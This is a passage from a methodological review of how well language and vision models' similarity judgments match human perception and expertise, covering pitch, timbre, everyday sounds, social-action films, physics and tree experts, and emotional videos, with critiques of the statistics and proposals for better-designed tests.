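so tones of 261.6 and 523.3 hertz have pitches of 60 and 72. Western listeners tend to hear tones an octave apart as especially similar. When the researchers averaged the ratings for all pairs the same number of semitones apart, similarity fell with distance but jumped at exactly 12 semitones, in the models' ratings as well as in people's. Multidimensional scaling of GPT-3's ratings arranged the tones in a spiral with one turn per octave, a well-known map of how people perceive pitch.

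The correlation of 0.92 is weak evidence about the octave, because only 13 of the 300 pairs are an octave apart. Suppose that people's similarity ratings fell evenly from almost 1 for neighbouring tones to 0 for tones 24 semitones apart, except for a rise of 0.3 at the octave. A rule that used only distance and ignored octaves would still correlate with those ratings at 0.97. The averages for each interval are much better evidence.

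Marjieh and colleagues describe GPT-4 as on par with human performance for pitch and consonants, the two sets for which they had enough data to check. Two halves of the human raters agreed at 0.90 for pitch and 0.46 for consonants, slightly below GPT-4's agreement with the whole group. But each half contains noise, so the halves agree with each other less closely than a perfect model would agree with everyone's average. The standard estimate of the maximum possible score, the square root of the reliability, is at least about 0.95 for pitch and 0.68 for consonants. GPT-4 was therefore close to the maximum for pitch but clearly below it for consonants.

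### Knowing about sounds and hearing them

None of these models heard a tone, but if a prompt gives two frequencies, a model can identify an octave by noticing that one number is twice the other, and many texts on music explain that such notes sound alike. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to explain its pitch ratings, it mentioned octaves, ratios and harmonic relations. A person deaf from birth who had studied acoustics could give the same ratings for the same reasons. Marjieh and colleagues make a similar comparison with people blind from birth, who can have a rich understanding of colour. They claim only that the results set a lower bound on how much can be learned about perception from text, and the data support that claim.

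Agreement was highest for pitch, loudness and colour, which numbers can specify, and lower for taste and timbre, where the obvious way to describe a stimulus in writing is to name it. A system that works from descriptions would be expected to show this pattern, but the human datasets also differ in size and quality, so the pattern is only suggestive. The timbre result uses twelve instruments, which make only 66 pairs. Its published 95% interval, 0.40 to 0.44, is far too narrow to account for the choice of instruments. Even if all 66 pairs were independent, the interval would be about 0.20 to 0.60.

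Training on images as well as text gave GPT-4 no special advantage with colour. Its correlation was 0.15 above the other models' average for colour, and 0.16 above it for pitch and for taste. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) compared GPT models' ratings of how strongly people experience words through different senses with people's own ratings. The larger models came closer to people, but all of them were further from people than people were from one another. GPT-4 also did better than GPT-4o, a later model designed to handle sound and images, so a wider range of inputs didn't guarantee more human-like ratings.

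A tester can separate the two abilities in a chat model that accepts sound by giving it recordings in one condition and written descriptions in another. The best stimuli have names that don't reveal the answer, such as an octave mistuned by a third of a semitone, or one violin note recorded in the same room and through a wall. If the model agrees with people no better when given recordings than when given descriptions, the test gives no sign that the model used the sound. The model might also turn each recording into a name and rate the names, much as GPT-4o gave more human-like ratings from its own descriptions of pictures. Using stimuli that share a name would prevent this.

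### Instrument timbre across seventeen datasets

Instrument names are a particularly poor substitute for timbre. In *Time-Frequency Scattering Accurately Models Auditory Similarities Between Instrumental Playing Techniques*, 31 people grouped 78 isolated notes by timbre. The notes varied in instrument, mute and playing technique, and people's groups were more flexible than a classification by instrument or technique. A model that receives only the word "violin" can't tell one violin note from another, so it can't reproduce such groups.

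Timbre researchers have studied the same question with many separate stimulus sets, which tests with word lists mostly lack. In *Learning metrics on spectrotemporal modulations reveals the perception of musical instrument timbre*, Thoret, Caramiaux and colleagues (2020) re-analysed 17 datasets from studies published between 1977 and 2016. They described each sound by how its energy varies across frequencies and over time. They then used a computer to learn how much to weight each kind of variation so that the distances between sounds approximated people's dissimilarity ratings.

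The researchers could only partially replicate the original results. Some acoustic cues were generic, while others were specific to one experiment. Thoret, Caramiaux and colleagues (2020) apparently describe the same work in *The different facets of timbre*. They call the specific cues context-driven and conclude that traditional analyses, which look for a few dimensions of timbre, have limits.

This is more direct evidence than most that similarity results carry over in part to other stimuli. It doesn't establish why the results differ, because experiments can vary in their listeners, recordings and instructions as well as their instruments. But the choice of instruments is a plausible cause, because listeners use different cues to identify different instruments. *Perceptually Salient Regions of the Modulation Power Spectrum for Musical Instrument Identification* reports that listeners identified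 the trombone, clarinet and cello mainly from slow variation over time and broad variation across frequencies. For the saxophone, the most useful variation was faster, at 10 to 30 cycles per second. A set with several saxophones could therefore give fast variation more influence on people's ratings than a set with several trombones would.

A network's rank could change from one timbre dataset to the next for the same reason. With 17 datasets, a tester could use some of them to choose the network's layer and weights, and score the network on the others.

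### Natural sounds and their names

Musical notes have one source and a clear start. Everyday sounds, such as a crying baby, also evoke what listeners know about the source. Giordano and colleagues examined how much people's similarity judgments depend on that knowledge and how much on the sound itself. In an earlier experiment, 20 people had judged the similarity of 80 sounds, and another 20 had judged written labels for the same sounds, such as "crying baby".

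Participants sorted the stimuli instead of rating pairs. Each person divided 40 sounds or labels into 15 groups, then repeatedly merged the two most similar groups until only one was left. The dissimilarity of two stimuli was the step at which they were first grouped together. Sorting is much faster than playing every pair, but the scale is coarse, because the 780 pairs can take at most 15 values for each person.

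Each person sorted living and non-living sources separately, so nobody compared a crying baby with a machine. This avoids the problem with Carlson's word list, in which the boundaries between categories could produce much of the score, but the data contain no information about how people relate living sources to non-living ones.

Giordano and colleagues compared three kinds of model:

- acoustic models, which measure properties such as loudness, pitch and roughness
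- language models of an early kind, which produce embeddings of the written labels
- neural networks trained to name the source of a recording

The sound-recognition networks predicted people's judgments of the sounds best, though their lead over the language models was only just statistically significant (p = 0.042). The language models were clearly best at predicting judgments of the labels. The networks also explained a part of the sound judgments that the acoustic and language models could not. Their middle layers, between the incoming sound and the final category, matched people best. The researchers suggest that people judge everyday sounds partly by intermediate properties, such as the source's material and how it produced the sound, but the study did not test those properties separately.

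A language model that agrees with people about the words "crying baby" and "barking dog" has therefore matched their judgments of the labels, which differ from their judgments of the sounds. Labels also tell raters what made the sound, whereas listeners have to work it out. *Dynamic Time-Locking Mechanism in the Cortical Representation of Spoken Words* reports an experiment in which people had to notice when two different recordings in a row had the same meaning. They noticed 94% of the repetitions for spoken words but only 78% for environmental sounds. If some listeners in a similarity test mistake frying for rain, their ratings will differ from those of a model given the correct labels, even if the listeners and the model would judge the labels identically. Asking listeners to name each sound afterwards would show how often this happens.

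Giordano and colleagues also tested whether the sound study's findings held for other stimuli. They used brain scans from five different people who had listened to 288 other sounds while doing a different task. Using the networks to link the two sets of sounds, they predicted the original listeners' judgments from these brain responses. The predictions reached 35% of the noise ceiling, which is modest but can't come from quirks of a single stimulus set.

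### Films of social action

Film adds movement and, when it shows people, relations between them. Garcia and colleagues used 250 three-second films of everyday social actions. At least ten people had rated each film on each of several scales, including how close the people in it were, whether they were communicating, and how pleasant the scene was. The researchers tested 348 image models, eight video models and more than 20 language models.

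The language models couldn't take film as input, so the researchers recruited 150 participants to describe the films, collected at least five captions for each, and gave the captions to the models. For each model and scale, they used 200 films to find a weighted combination of the model's activations that predicted the human ratings, then tested it on the other 50. RSA, by contrast, compares distances without fitting weights to each rating. Fitting weights shows whether information about communication, for example, is available in a network, but not how much that information contributes to the similarities between its activations for different films.

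The table gives the correlations between predicted and actual ratings for the caption model and the image model with the best average over the eight scales.

| Human rating | Caption model (MiniLM) | Image model (CLIP) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the scene | 0.764 | 0.771 |
| Distance between people | 0.664 | 0.660 |
| People facing each other | 0.534 | 0.781 |
| Action directed at an object | 0.576 | 0.535 |
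| Communicating | 0.635 | 0.492 |
| Acting jointly | 0.583 | 0.319 |
| Pleasantness | 0.692 | 0.718 |
| Arousal (emotional intensity) | 0.684 | 0.392 |

With only 50 test films, a correlation of 0.70 has a 95% interval of about 0.52 to 0.82, so most of the small differences in the table mean little. The overall pattern is more reliable because it holds across many models. An image model did best on each of the first three ratings, which concern space and position. A language model did best on each of the other five, even though image models had far more chances to come first. No video model ranked in the top 30 by average score, but as a group, video models did better than image models on communication, pleasantness and arousal.

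This comparison doesn't show that language models understand social scenes better than vision models do, because the people who wrote the captions had already watched the films, recognized the actions and decided what was worth mentioning. Each language score therefore reflects human vision as well as the model. The caption writers were also told to describe the actions and interactions, which Garcia and colleagues acknowledge may have favoured the language models. For example, a caption with the word "talking" almost states the rating for communication.

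Shuffling the words in each caption lowered the models' scores for only two of the eight ratings, the size of the scene and acting jointly. For most of the ratings, then, the models did not need information about who did what to whom.

Captions also leave out details that few people would bother to write down, such as two speakers facing each other. This may be why the image model did so much better on that scale. *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding* (2025) argues that people and machines both use the position of bodies in space.

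The ranking changed again when Garcia and colleagues predicted the brain activity of four people who had watched the films in a scanner. No language model was the best predictor in any of the brain regions they examined. On average, video models did better than image models in several regions that respond to motion and bodies. No single kind of model was most human-like on both ratings and brain activity.

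### Choosing the odd film out

Garcia and Isik (2025), in *A Large-Scale Study of Social Scene Judgments*, collected odd-one-out choices for the same 250 films, because ratings on named scales can't show which properties people use when none are named. Similarities between captions explained 17.0% of the variation in people's judgments, compared with 13.4% for the best image model and 12.7% for the best video model. Among the human ratings, intimacy was the best single predictor, explaining about 10%, though further analysis suggested this was largely because some films had children in them.

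In a later analysis, *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, Garcia and Isik (2025) used 49,484 choices by 245 people to test 14 vision models, two models that combine vision with language, and 22 caption models. They report that the best caption model matched human judgments better than any vision model did, though its lead over the best video model was small. On 368 test triplets, the caption model chose the same film as people did 259 times, and X3D-M, a video model from 2020, did so 252 times. V-JEPA 2.1, a much newer model trained on large amounts of unlabeled video, did so only 212 times, so that training evidently didn't produce human-like social similarity by itself.

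The researchers then adjusted less than 2% of V-JEPA 2.1's parameters using human choices about 200 films. On the other 50 films, the correlation between its distances and people's rose from 0.24 to 0.41, above the caption model's 0.37. A copy adjusted to imitate the caption model's similarities reached only 0.35, so the human choices provided information that the captions did not. The small size of the adjustment suggests that the network already held much of the relevant information but gave it little weight.

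The adjustment also helped with very different films, in which two geometric shapes interact in a simple animated world with no faces or bodies. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the network's activations for 400 animations and tested it on 100 others. Its accuracy rose from 55% before the adjustment to 81% after, close to the average agreement among people, which was about 83%.

Garcia and Isik report that the best adjusted network reached 81% of the noise ceiling, but they probably set the ceiling too low. Their ceiling is a squared correlation of 0.213, which appears to be the square of the agreement between two halves of the human data (about 0.46). The formula used for pitch gives a ceiling of about 0.46 for the squared correlation, and the best network's 0.172 is 37% of that.

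The test data are also sparse. People judged only 637 of the 1,225 pairs of test films, and each judged pair appeared in fewer than two triplets on average. The researchers estimated the uncertainty of the improvement by resampling pairs as though they were independent. Resampling whole films would give a wider interval, although an improvement this large might well remain statistically significant.

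### From three seconds to a whole film

All 250 films together last twelve and a half minutes, so the test can't measure knowledge that takes time to build up. In a full-length film, a handshake can be a betrayal because of a scene an hour earlier. Comparing three two-hour films would be impractical, because watching them takes six hours and the answer would depend heavily on what the viewer remembered.

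Sampling is also harder for the model. At the rate Garcia and colleagues used, a two-hour film would yield 16,800 frames. Taking fewer would save computation but could miss a glance that gives a scene its meaning, and a transcript would omit it too. Contamination is a problem with famous films, because a model can compare their plots from reviews and summaries without using any of the frames.

A more practical design would use scenes from one new film. One group of people would watch the whole film and then judge the similarity of 40 short excerpts, while a second group would judge the excerpts without seeing the rest. The difference between the groups' dissimilarity matrices would show how knowing the story changes people's judgments. The tester could then give a model the excerpts with and without the rest of the film and check whether its judgments changed in the same way, which a high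 score on the excerpts alone wouldn't show.

### Natural or controlled material

Natural sounds and films make a test more like ordinary life than isolated tones do, but researchers disagree about whether they make it better. The neuroscientists Nastase, Goldstein and Hasson defend natural material in *Keep it real* (2020), arguing that simplified stimuli may not engage the knowledge researchers want to study. But Rust and Movshon argue in *In praise of artifice* (2005) that natural material mixes many features together, which makes it hard to explain why a model succeeds. Bowers and colleagues apply a similar criticism to image-recognition networks in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (2023).

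Garcia and colleagues' results give some support to the defenders of natural material. In earlier work with still images, language models predicted brain responses to scenes well, and fairly simple networks seemed able to extract pleasantness and arousal. With films of social action, language models predicted brain responses poorly, and few vision models matched people's emotional ratings. A researcher who had used only still images could easily have expected both earlier findings to hold for moving scenes. But the films also differed from the images in subject and source, so movement may not fully explain the different results.

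The link between intimacy and children supports the critics. Children often appear in affectionate scenes in everyday films, so a model that only detects children would match people's judgments of intimacy. More films from the same source would have the same correlation. Statistical methods can estimate how much intimacy helps predict people's judgments beyond the presence of children, but they can't attribute the part that both predict equally well to one or the other. Giordano and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about sound, and call for stimulus sets designed to separate how a source produces a sound from the sound's acoustics and general meaning.

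Natural recordings can answer part of this objection if researchers select them carefully. Webster, Skipper-Kallal and colleagues (2017), in *Divergent Human Cortical Regions for Processing Distinct Acoustic-Semantic Categories of Natural Sounds*, compared the sounds animals make by moving with the sounds of their voices. They matched the two groups for duration and intensity, so neither property could explain a difference in brain responses. The groups could still differ in other ways, such as pitch.

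Researchers can also edit natural clips by reversing them, removing the sound or hiding the faces. If reversing a film changes people's judgments but not a model's output, the model fails to capture something about the order of events. Editing changes one thing at a time and keeps most of the natural detail, but a heavily edited clip may look strange enough to change how people judge it. A third option is to fit a model to natural films and test it on artificial ones, as Garcia and Isik did with the animated shapes. The animations contain no children, faces or furniture, so a model's success on them can't depend on those features.

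For intimacy, selecting films would probably work best. The tester could collect equal numbers of films showing a parent hugging a child, a child buying a ticket, two adults embracing, and an adult buying a ticket. If the reference film shows a parent hugging a child, people who care most about intimacy would choose the embracing adults as more similar, while a model that only detects children would choose the child buying a ticket.

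## Testing expert knowledge

Everyday films and lists of common nouns suit participants with no special training, so a tester can't use them to find out whether a model knows physics as a physicist does or trees as a botanist does.

### Expertise as organization

Experts know more facts than beginners and organize their knowledge differently. A beginner may group two physics problems because both involve a ramp, while a physicist separates them because one requires conservation of energy and the other Newton's second law. Similarity tests measure expertise by this difference in how people organize a domain.

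A set of common objects can't show whether a model has expert knowledge. A physicist and a history student would probably give similar ratings to dogs, carrots and chairs, and if experts and beginners rank all the pairs in the same order, no score can show which group a model resembles. Researchers also tend to remove the items on which the two groups would differ, as Hebart and colleagues did when they dropped bird species from THINGS.

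### Sorting physics problems

The classic demonstration of this difference is *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, by Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981). They gave 24 textbook problems, each typed on a card, to eight advanced PhD students in physics and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. Without using pencil or paper, both groups sorted the cards by how they would solve the problems.

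The experts and novices made almost the same number of categories, averaging 8.4 and 8.6, but they used different criteria. All eight novices grouped two problems about rotating disks, and seven grouped two about blocks on inclined planes. Six of the eight experts grouped two problems that look different but can both be solved by conservation of energy. The experts also took longer, 45 seconds a problem compared with 30 for the novices, perhaps because finding the principle takes more work than noticing an inclined plane.

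Chi and colleagues then wrote 20 new problems that roughly crossed objects with principles, so that springs, for example, appeared in problems with different solutions. One pair was identical except for the question at the end. A novice sorted the problems entirely by surface features, putting two momentum problems under conservation of energy because their wording mentioned energy. A fourth-year physics student used principles but still separated force problems with springs from other force problems. A graduate student classified four problems differently from the researchers, and a professor only one, although the professor had already worked out how he would solve each problem for another task. Chi and colleagues present this second experiment through these individual sorters, so it illustrates the difference between novices and experts well but doesn't show how common each pattern is.

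Mason and Singh later used some of the original problems in *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses* and reported findings that contrast with Chi's. Their *Assessing expertise in introductory physics using categorization task* measured how expertise was distributed within three classes of more than a hundred students each, treating "novice" as a range rather than a single type. Kortemeyer (2025), in *The Boiling-Frog Problem of Physics Education*, calls Chi's experiment notoriously difficult to replicate. One of the two papers he cites for this is about selecting problems that separate experts from novices, so the choice of stimuli matters here too.

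### Tree experts with different jobs

Physicists at least agree on which principles exist, but in other fields, people with equal experience may organize the same things for different purposes. Douglas Medin and colleagues found this in 1997 when they asked 24 tree experts from the Chicago area to sort the names of 48 species into groups that "go together by nature". The experts then merged their groups into larger ones and split them into smaller ones, which gave a distance between each pair of species.

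According to the summary in *Tall is typical* (Lynch, Coley and Medin, 2000), the taxonomists' sorting correlated at 0.97 with the scientific classification, and they made no groups based on practical goals. Landscapers made the most such groups, including street trees, shade trees and ornamental trees. The parks maintenance workers' main practical group was "weed trees", which grow fast, have weak wood and create maintenance work.

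Despite these differences, most of the groups the experts made followed biological kinship or form, and a statistical test confirmed a consensus about which trees were similar. In a new experiment, Lynch and colleagues asked the same kinds of expert, along with 20 undergraduates, how good an example of a tree each species was. The average ratings of the three occupations correlated with one another at 0.75 to 0.81, while those of the experts as a whole correlated with the students' at only 0.38. The students ranked the Amur maple first, while the experts ranked it 46th. Few of the students had heard of it, so they presumably assumed it was like other maples. These ratings measure typicality rather than similarity, but they suggest that the gap between experts and the public is much wider than the gap between kinds of expert.

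Experts who agree about similarity may still use it differently. In *Inductive Reasoning in Folkbiological Thought*, Coley, Medin and colleagues (1996) told tree experts about two new diseases, one affecting a pine and a willow and the other affecting two kinds of birch. They asked which disease would probably spread to more other kinds of tree. Over several such problems, taxonomists chose the disease of the less similar pair 86% of the time and landscapers 71%, but maintenance workers only 27%. Almost all the maintenance workers chose the birch disease, often arguing that birches are widely planted and fall ill easily. Coley and colleagues had calculated similarity from the experts' own sorting, so a test based on the sorting alone would have missed this difference. The cause of the difference is uncertain, because the maintenance workers also tended to have less formal education.

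### Whose judgments should a model match?

The right standard of comparison depends on the claim being tested. To find out whether a model will organize a subject the way the model's users do, a tester should compare it with the average person, even where that person is wrong. To find out whether it has a profession's shared knowledge, the tester should compare it with the average expert. If the model is supposed to stand in for a particular doctor or teacher, the only suitable standard is that individual.

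Averaging experts' ratings is risky when the experts disagree for good reasons. The table gives two invented sets of similarity ratings for four trees, one from a taxonomist who considers only genus and one from a landscaper who considers only size.

| Pair | Taxonomist | Landscaper | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tall maple, small maple | 90 | 10 | 50 |
| Tall ash, small ash | 90 | 10 | 50 |
| Tall maple, tall ash | 10 | 90 | 50 |
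| Small maple, small ash | 10 | 90 | 50 |
| Tall maple, small ash | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Small maple, tall ash | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Averaging the two experts' similarity judgments makes the tall maple exactly as similar to the small maple as to the tall ash, which neither expert believes. A model that perfectly copies the taxonomist correlates at only 0.5 with this average, while a model that copies the average correlates at 1, although nobody organizes trees that way.

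The common benchmark of comparing a model's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with each other also fails. The two experts correlate with each other at −0.5, while the model that copies their average correlates with each of them at 0.5. A tester could easily take this as proof that the model had reached expert level. The tester can avoid this mistake by looking for subgroups before averaging, scoring the model against each subgroup, and reporting its best match with any single expert. Real experts will seldom differ this sharply, but the eight raters of the 67-word list agreed only moderately even about everyday nouns.

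Sometimes a tester can use a standard that doesn't depend on a panel. The taxonomists followed the scientific classification so closely that a tester could almost have used it instead of them. In physics, the tester can solve each problem and establish which principle it needs. Such a standard can serve as an answer key, but only for the purpose the field devised it for; botanical classification, for example, doesn't group trees by whether they clog gutters.

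### Few experts and unfamiliar items

Experts are hard to recruit, and Medin's group of taxonomists had only five members. A panel of that size can be enough if its members broadly agree. If any two experts typically correlate at 0.5, the average of five would correlate at about 0.91 with the average of a very large panel of similar experts. But five people are too few to show whether the profession contains subgroups.

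Experts' time is also limited, and specialized items take longer to judge than nouns. Chi's experts sorted 24 problems in 18 minutes. Rating all 276 pairs, at 45 seconds a pair, would have taken each expert almost three and a half hours. A single round of sorting misses some detail, but merging and splitting the piles, as the tree experts did, recovers some of it.

Beginners may not recognize the items at all. Lynch and colleagues had no direct measure of how similar the students thought the trees were, so they used scientific classification instead. A tester could explain each item, but the explanation can supply the knowledge being tested. For instance, describing the Amur maple as a small ornamental tree invites people to group it by size and use. The model should receive the same explanations as the people.

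### Naming a principle without using it

A language model is trained on a great deal of expert writing, so it may name the right principle and still compare cases by their wording. Chi and colleagues saw something similar in people when they gave two experts and two novices three minutes to say everything they could about problems of a given type. On inclined planes, one novice listed angles, masses and friction, and mentioned conservation of energy only at the end, without offering it as a way to solve problems. An expert began with Newton's laws and conservation of energy, and connected them to a choice of method by explaining when each applies.

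Models can easily reproduce expert attitudes. Kortemeyer had GPT-5 Thinking, an OpenAI model from 2025, complete five runs of a questionnaire on attitudes to learning science, and every answer matched the expert view. He describes the result as a simulated stance, not evidence of belief. The result is also poor evidence of how the model would group two problems.

### Comparisons with language models so far

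There is little direct evidence on how models group specialized material. The closest counterpart to Chi's experiment is in another part of Kortemeyer's article, where he gave GPT-5 Thinking 60 multiple-choice questions from two of his own final exams, all at once, and asked it to sort them by similarity of solution, as in Chi's study. The questions didn't come from a textbook, so the model is unlikely to have seen them in that form. The model sorted them into 18 categories, such as forces, fluids, circuits and optics. Kortemeyer places these categories between surface features and abstract principles, and concludes that the sorting was not novice-like.

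That conclusion is reasonable, but the test was easy. Many of the categories resemble textbook chapters, and a model could assign a question to "circuits" from the word "capacitor" alone. Unlike Chi's 20 problems, the exams were not designed to separate the objects in a question from the principles behind it. No people sorted the same questions, so there is no score for alignment between the model's sorting and theirs, and Kortemeyer judged the categories himself. The model's training data also very likely covered Chi's famous result, and the prompt included an instruction to attend to solutions.

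Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer (2026), in *Testing the Validity of Embedding-Based Similarity and Clustering for Handwritten Physics Solutions*, reached a less favourable conclusion about embeddings. They had GPT-5.4 transcribe 992 handwritten solutions from an engineering thermodynamics exam in five ways, from a nearly literal copy to a short account of what the student did, and applied nine embedding methods to the transcriptions. If embeddings captured what graders care about, solutions with similar embeddings should have received similar marks. The relationship between embedding similarity and marks was consistent but modest. After experiments with a synthetic set of problem solutions, the researchers suggested that embeddings behave like novices, in that surface features strongly influence which solutions are placed close together.

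Exam marks are a weak standard for similarity, though. The researchers point out that one student may lose a point for a wrong sign and another for a wrong unit, and that two correct solutions may take different routes. A physicist's similarity judgments might therefore also predict the marks only modestly. The synthetic experiments are more relevant to expertise, but they concern embeddings, while Kortemeyer's sorting test concerned a chat model's answers. Together, the two studies don't show that any one model both states expert principles and fails to use them.

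Results in physics may also be a poor guide to other fields. *T-FIX* (2025) scored six leading models on how well their explanations met experts' criteria. Scores typically ranged from 0.63 to 0.91 in cosmology and psychology, but from 0.22 to 0.68 in medicine, and no prompting method consistently improved them. The models were explaining their answers, not comparing cases, so the scores don't directly measure judgments of similarity, but they make it risky to assume that a model that uses physicists' categories would also use physicians' categories.

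### A test with matched problems

A better test would use problems for which surface features and principles lead to different answers. *Teaching the science of learning* illustrates this with three problems adapted from Chi, in which one pair looks alike and another pair involves conservation of energy. A tester could write many such triplets and ask a model which of two problems is more similar to the third.

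| Role | Problem | Object | Principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | A block slides from rest down a smooth, curved ramp. How fast is it moving at the bottom? | Ramp | Conservation of energy |
| Surface match | A block sits still on a rough, straight ramp. How much friction is holding it? | Ramp | Newton's laws |
| Principle match | A compressed spring fires a ball straight up. How high does it rise? | Spring | Conservation of energy |

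Combining four kinds of object with three principles gives 12 problems. These can form 72 triplets, each with a reference problem, one option that shares only its object, and one that shares only its principle. A system would choose the principle match 0% of the time if it considered only objects, 50% if it guessed, and 100% if it considered only principles. Adding problems with misleading wording, like Chi's momentum problems that mention energy, would detect a model that relies on keywords. At 45 seconds a triplet, each expert would need about 54 minutes.

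The tester should put three questions to the model in separate sessions:

- which principle solves each problem, with the problems shown one at a time
- which option would be solved more like the reference problem
- which option is more similar, with no respect named

A model that answers the first question correctly but picks surface matches on the second can name the principle but doesn't use it to compare cases. If it picks surface matches only on the third question, the result is harder to interpret, since an expert might also choose the two ramps when the question doesn't mention solutions. The tester therefore needs experts and students to answer the same questions. The tester should calculate the margin of error by resampling the 12 problems, because the 72 triplets reuse them. Using several versions of each problem would narrow that margin.

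A tester could adapt the design to medicine by replacing the principle with a confirmed diagnosis. The reference could be a patient with chest pain from a heart attack, and the two options could be a patient with chest pain from heartburn and a patient whose heart attack causes mainly nausea. But occupation may matter here, as it did with the trees. If the reference is a severe asthma attack, a lung specialist might pair it with a mild one, while an emergency nurse might pair it with a heart attack because both patients need help immediately. The tester would then have to score the model against each group separately.

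## Testing knowledge of emotion

In medicine, a tester can check similarity judgments against a confirmed diagnosis. Emotion has no comparable standard, because the best evidence of what a film makes people feel is usually their own reports, which often differ. Knowledge of emotion also covers several abilities that are easy to confuse in a test.

### Knowing, recognizing, predicting and feeling

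The claim that a model understands emotion could mean any of four things:

- It knows what emotion words mean, such as how envy differs from jealousy.
- It recognizes the emotion that someone expresses in words, voice or face.
- It predicts what a reader, listener or viewer will feel.
- It has feelings of its own.

A model could have one of these abilities without the others. When a film villain laughs at a victim, the villain expresses joy, but most viewers feel fear or disgust. A model that answers "joy" has recognized the villain's expression, but its answer is wrong if the question was about the viewer's emotion.

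Similarity tests can provide evidence about word meanings, expressed emotions and viewers' reactions. They can't show whether a model feels anything, because they only compare its answers with people's. A system can predict that people will find a clip frightening without being afraid itself.

### How many emotions a stimulus set can show

If a test uses only the words "joy", "calm", "fear" and "boredom", two dimensions are enough to separate them: pleasantness, which psychologists call valence, and intensity, which they call arousal. Joy is pleasant and intense, calm is pleasant and mild, fear is unpleasant and intense, and boredom is unpleasant and mild. If the test also includes "anger", it may need a third dimension to separate anger from fear, because both are unpleasant and intense. In general, a map of n stimuli needs at most n − 1 dimensions, so a test with six photographs of faces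 cannot reveal more than five.

Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner avoided this limit in 2017 by using about 2,180 different short videos, with subjects ranging from cute animals to injuries. For each video, 9 to 17 people chose from 34 emotion words to report what they felt. Cowen and Keltner argued that the reports contained 27 distinct categories of emotion, with continuous gradients between them instead of sharp boundaries.

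The number of emotion dimensions a study finds depends on its materials and the answers participants can give. *Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures elicited by video clips* (Asanuma, Koide-Majima and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier Japanese study with 550 videos and 80 emotion words found 18 to 36 dimensions related to brain activity, depending on the participant. For music, Cowen and others reported at least 13 dimensions across cultures. These figures come from different methods, so they don't count the same thing, but all are far higher than a few faces or words could produce.

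The rival view is that a few dimensions are enough to describe emotions. James Russell's 1980 circumplex model arranges feelings by valence and arousal. In Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion, people build states such as fear and anger in the moment from more basic ingredients. A defender of this view could argue that a cliff edge and an insult produce similarly unpleasant, intense feelings, which people label differently because the situations differ. Some of the 27 categories would then reflect what the videos show rather than additional basic kinds of feeling.

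In videos of this kind, content and emotion vary together, as intimacy and the presence of children did in the films of social action, so adding more of them can't show which of the two a model's answers depend on. The tester needs clips that separate them, such as one dog playing, another snarling and a third lying injured.

### Emotional videos judged by two models

*Bridging the behavior-neural gap* (Du, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used the 2,180 videos to study two models with the triplet method. Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, made 5.5 million choices from human-written captions. Qwen2-VL, a multimodal model with 7 billion parameters, made 7.1 million choices from the videos themselves, receiving about ten frames from a five-second video. Qwen2-VL's choices cover 0.41% of all possible triplets and include each pair of videos about nine times.

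The models had to pick which of three videos evoked a noticeably different emotional response from the other two. The researchers prompted them to act as an expert able to feel emotions, and to describe each video's content and their response to it before choosing. Any feelings expressed in the answers are therefore part of a role the researchers assigned. Qwen2-VL at first tended to pick the last video, so the researchers changed the prompt's layout until this tendency disappeared.

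They then used SPoSE to reduce each model's choices to 30 dimensions. Many of these correspond to recognizable emotions. For example, one of Qwen2-VL's dimensions correlates at 0.79 with people's ratings of craving, and one of Llama's at 0.73 with their ratings of romance. To test how well the dimensions preserve human categories, the researchers checked whether each video's own category was among the three nearest to it, out of 27. This was true for 72% of videos with Llama's dimensions and 70% with Qwen2-VL's. Chance would be about 11% if the categories were equal in size.

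Du and colleagues conclude that the models organize emotions mainly by category but blend in broader properties such as safety and control. They suggest that this reconciles the two views of emotion. Their evidence is weaker than these conclusions imply. They count a dimension as interpretable if it correlates above 0.1 with any human rating, so the two may share only about 1% of their variation. The prompt may also have favoured categories, since the models had to put each response into words before comparing the videos.

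The 30 dimensions are weak evidence of how many emotions there are. The researchers chose 30 because predictions had stopped improving by that point, and they used it for every system, including one based on human ratings of only 14 properties, such as valence, arousal and fairness. SPoSE also allows no negative weights, so it may need separate dimensions for the two ends of one scale.

The models' choices also appear simpler than people's ratings. The researchers kept only the most important dimensions for each video and checked how well these still predicted choices. Preserving 95% to 99% of the accuracy took one to four dimensions for Qwen2-VL, three or four for Llama, and six to ten for human ratings.

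### Did the model predict brain activity better than people's reports?

Du and colleagues used brain scans of five people who had watched all the videos to compare similarities in brain activity with similarities from the models and from human ratings. Qwen2-VL's similarities matched the scans better than Llama's did, and better than those from people's category ratings, their ratings of the 14 properties, or both combined. In some brain areas, its score was up to 160% of the best human-based score. The advantage appeared in all five people. Qwen2-VL also tended to do better with a second method, which used the 30 dimensions to predict the activity of each small volume of brain tissue.

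The researchers had proposed that rating scales distort people's feelings and that similarity judgments describe them more faithfully. They take Qwen2-VL's advantage as strong support for this, but the comparison changes two things at once, as the table shows.

| Source of judgments | Ratings of single videos | Triplet choices |
|---|---|---|
| People | Collected in 2017 | Calculated from the 2017 ratings |
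| Models | Not collected | Collected |

A program simulated all the human choices in the triplet task. For each triplet, it found the two videos with the most similar human ratings and named the third as the odd one out. These simulated choices contain only information that was already in the ratings, so they can't show whether real triplet choices would predict brain activity better. Qwen2-VL's advantage could come from the task, the model or both. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the human choices were simulated and suggest collecting real ones.

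Collecting 7.1 million human choices would be impractical, since playing three five-second clips for each would take nearly 30,000 hours. A smaller test would be feasible with the 66 prototypical videos that the researchers selected for another part of the study. These form 45,760 triplets, which would take about 190 hours to play once. If people's triplet choices matched the scans better than their ratings did, that would support the criticism of rating scales. Otherwise, something else would have to explain Qwen2-VL's advantage.

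One possible explanation is noise in the ratings. With nine raters, one person's answer changes a video's score for an emotion by 11 percentage points. Qwen2-VL's similarities may be less noisy because they combine many choices about each video.

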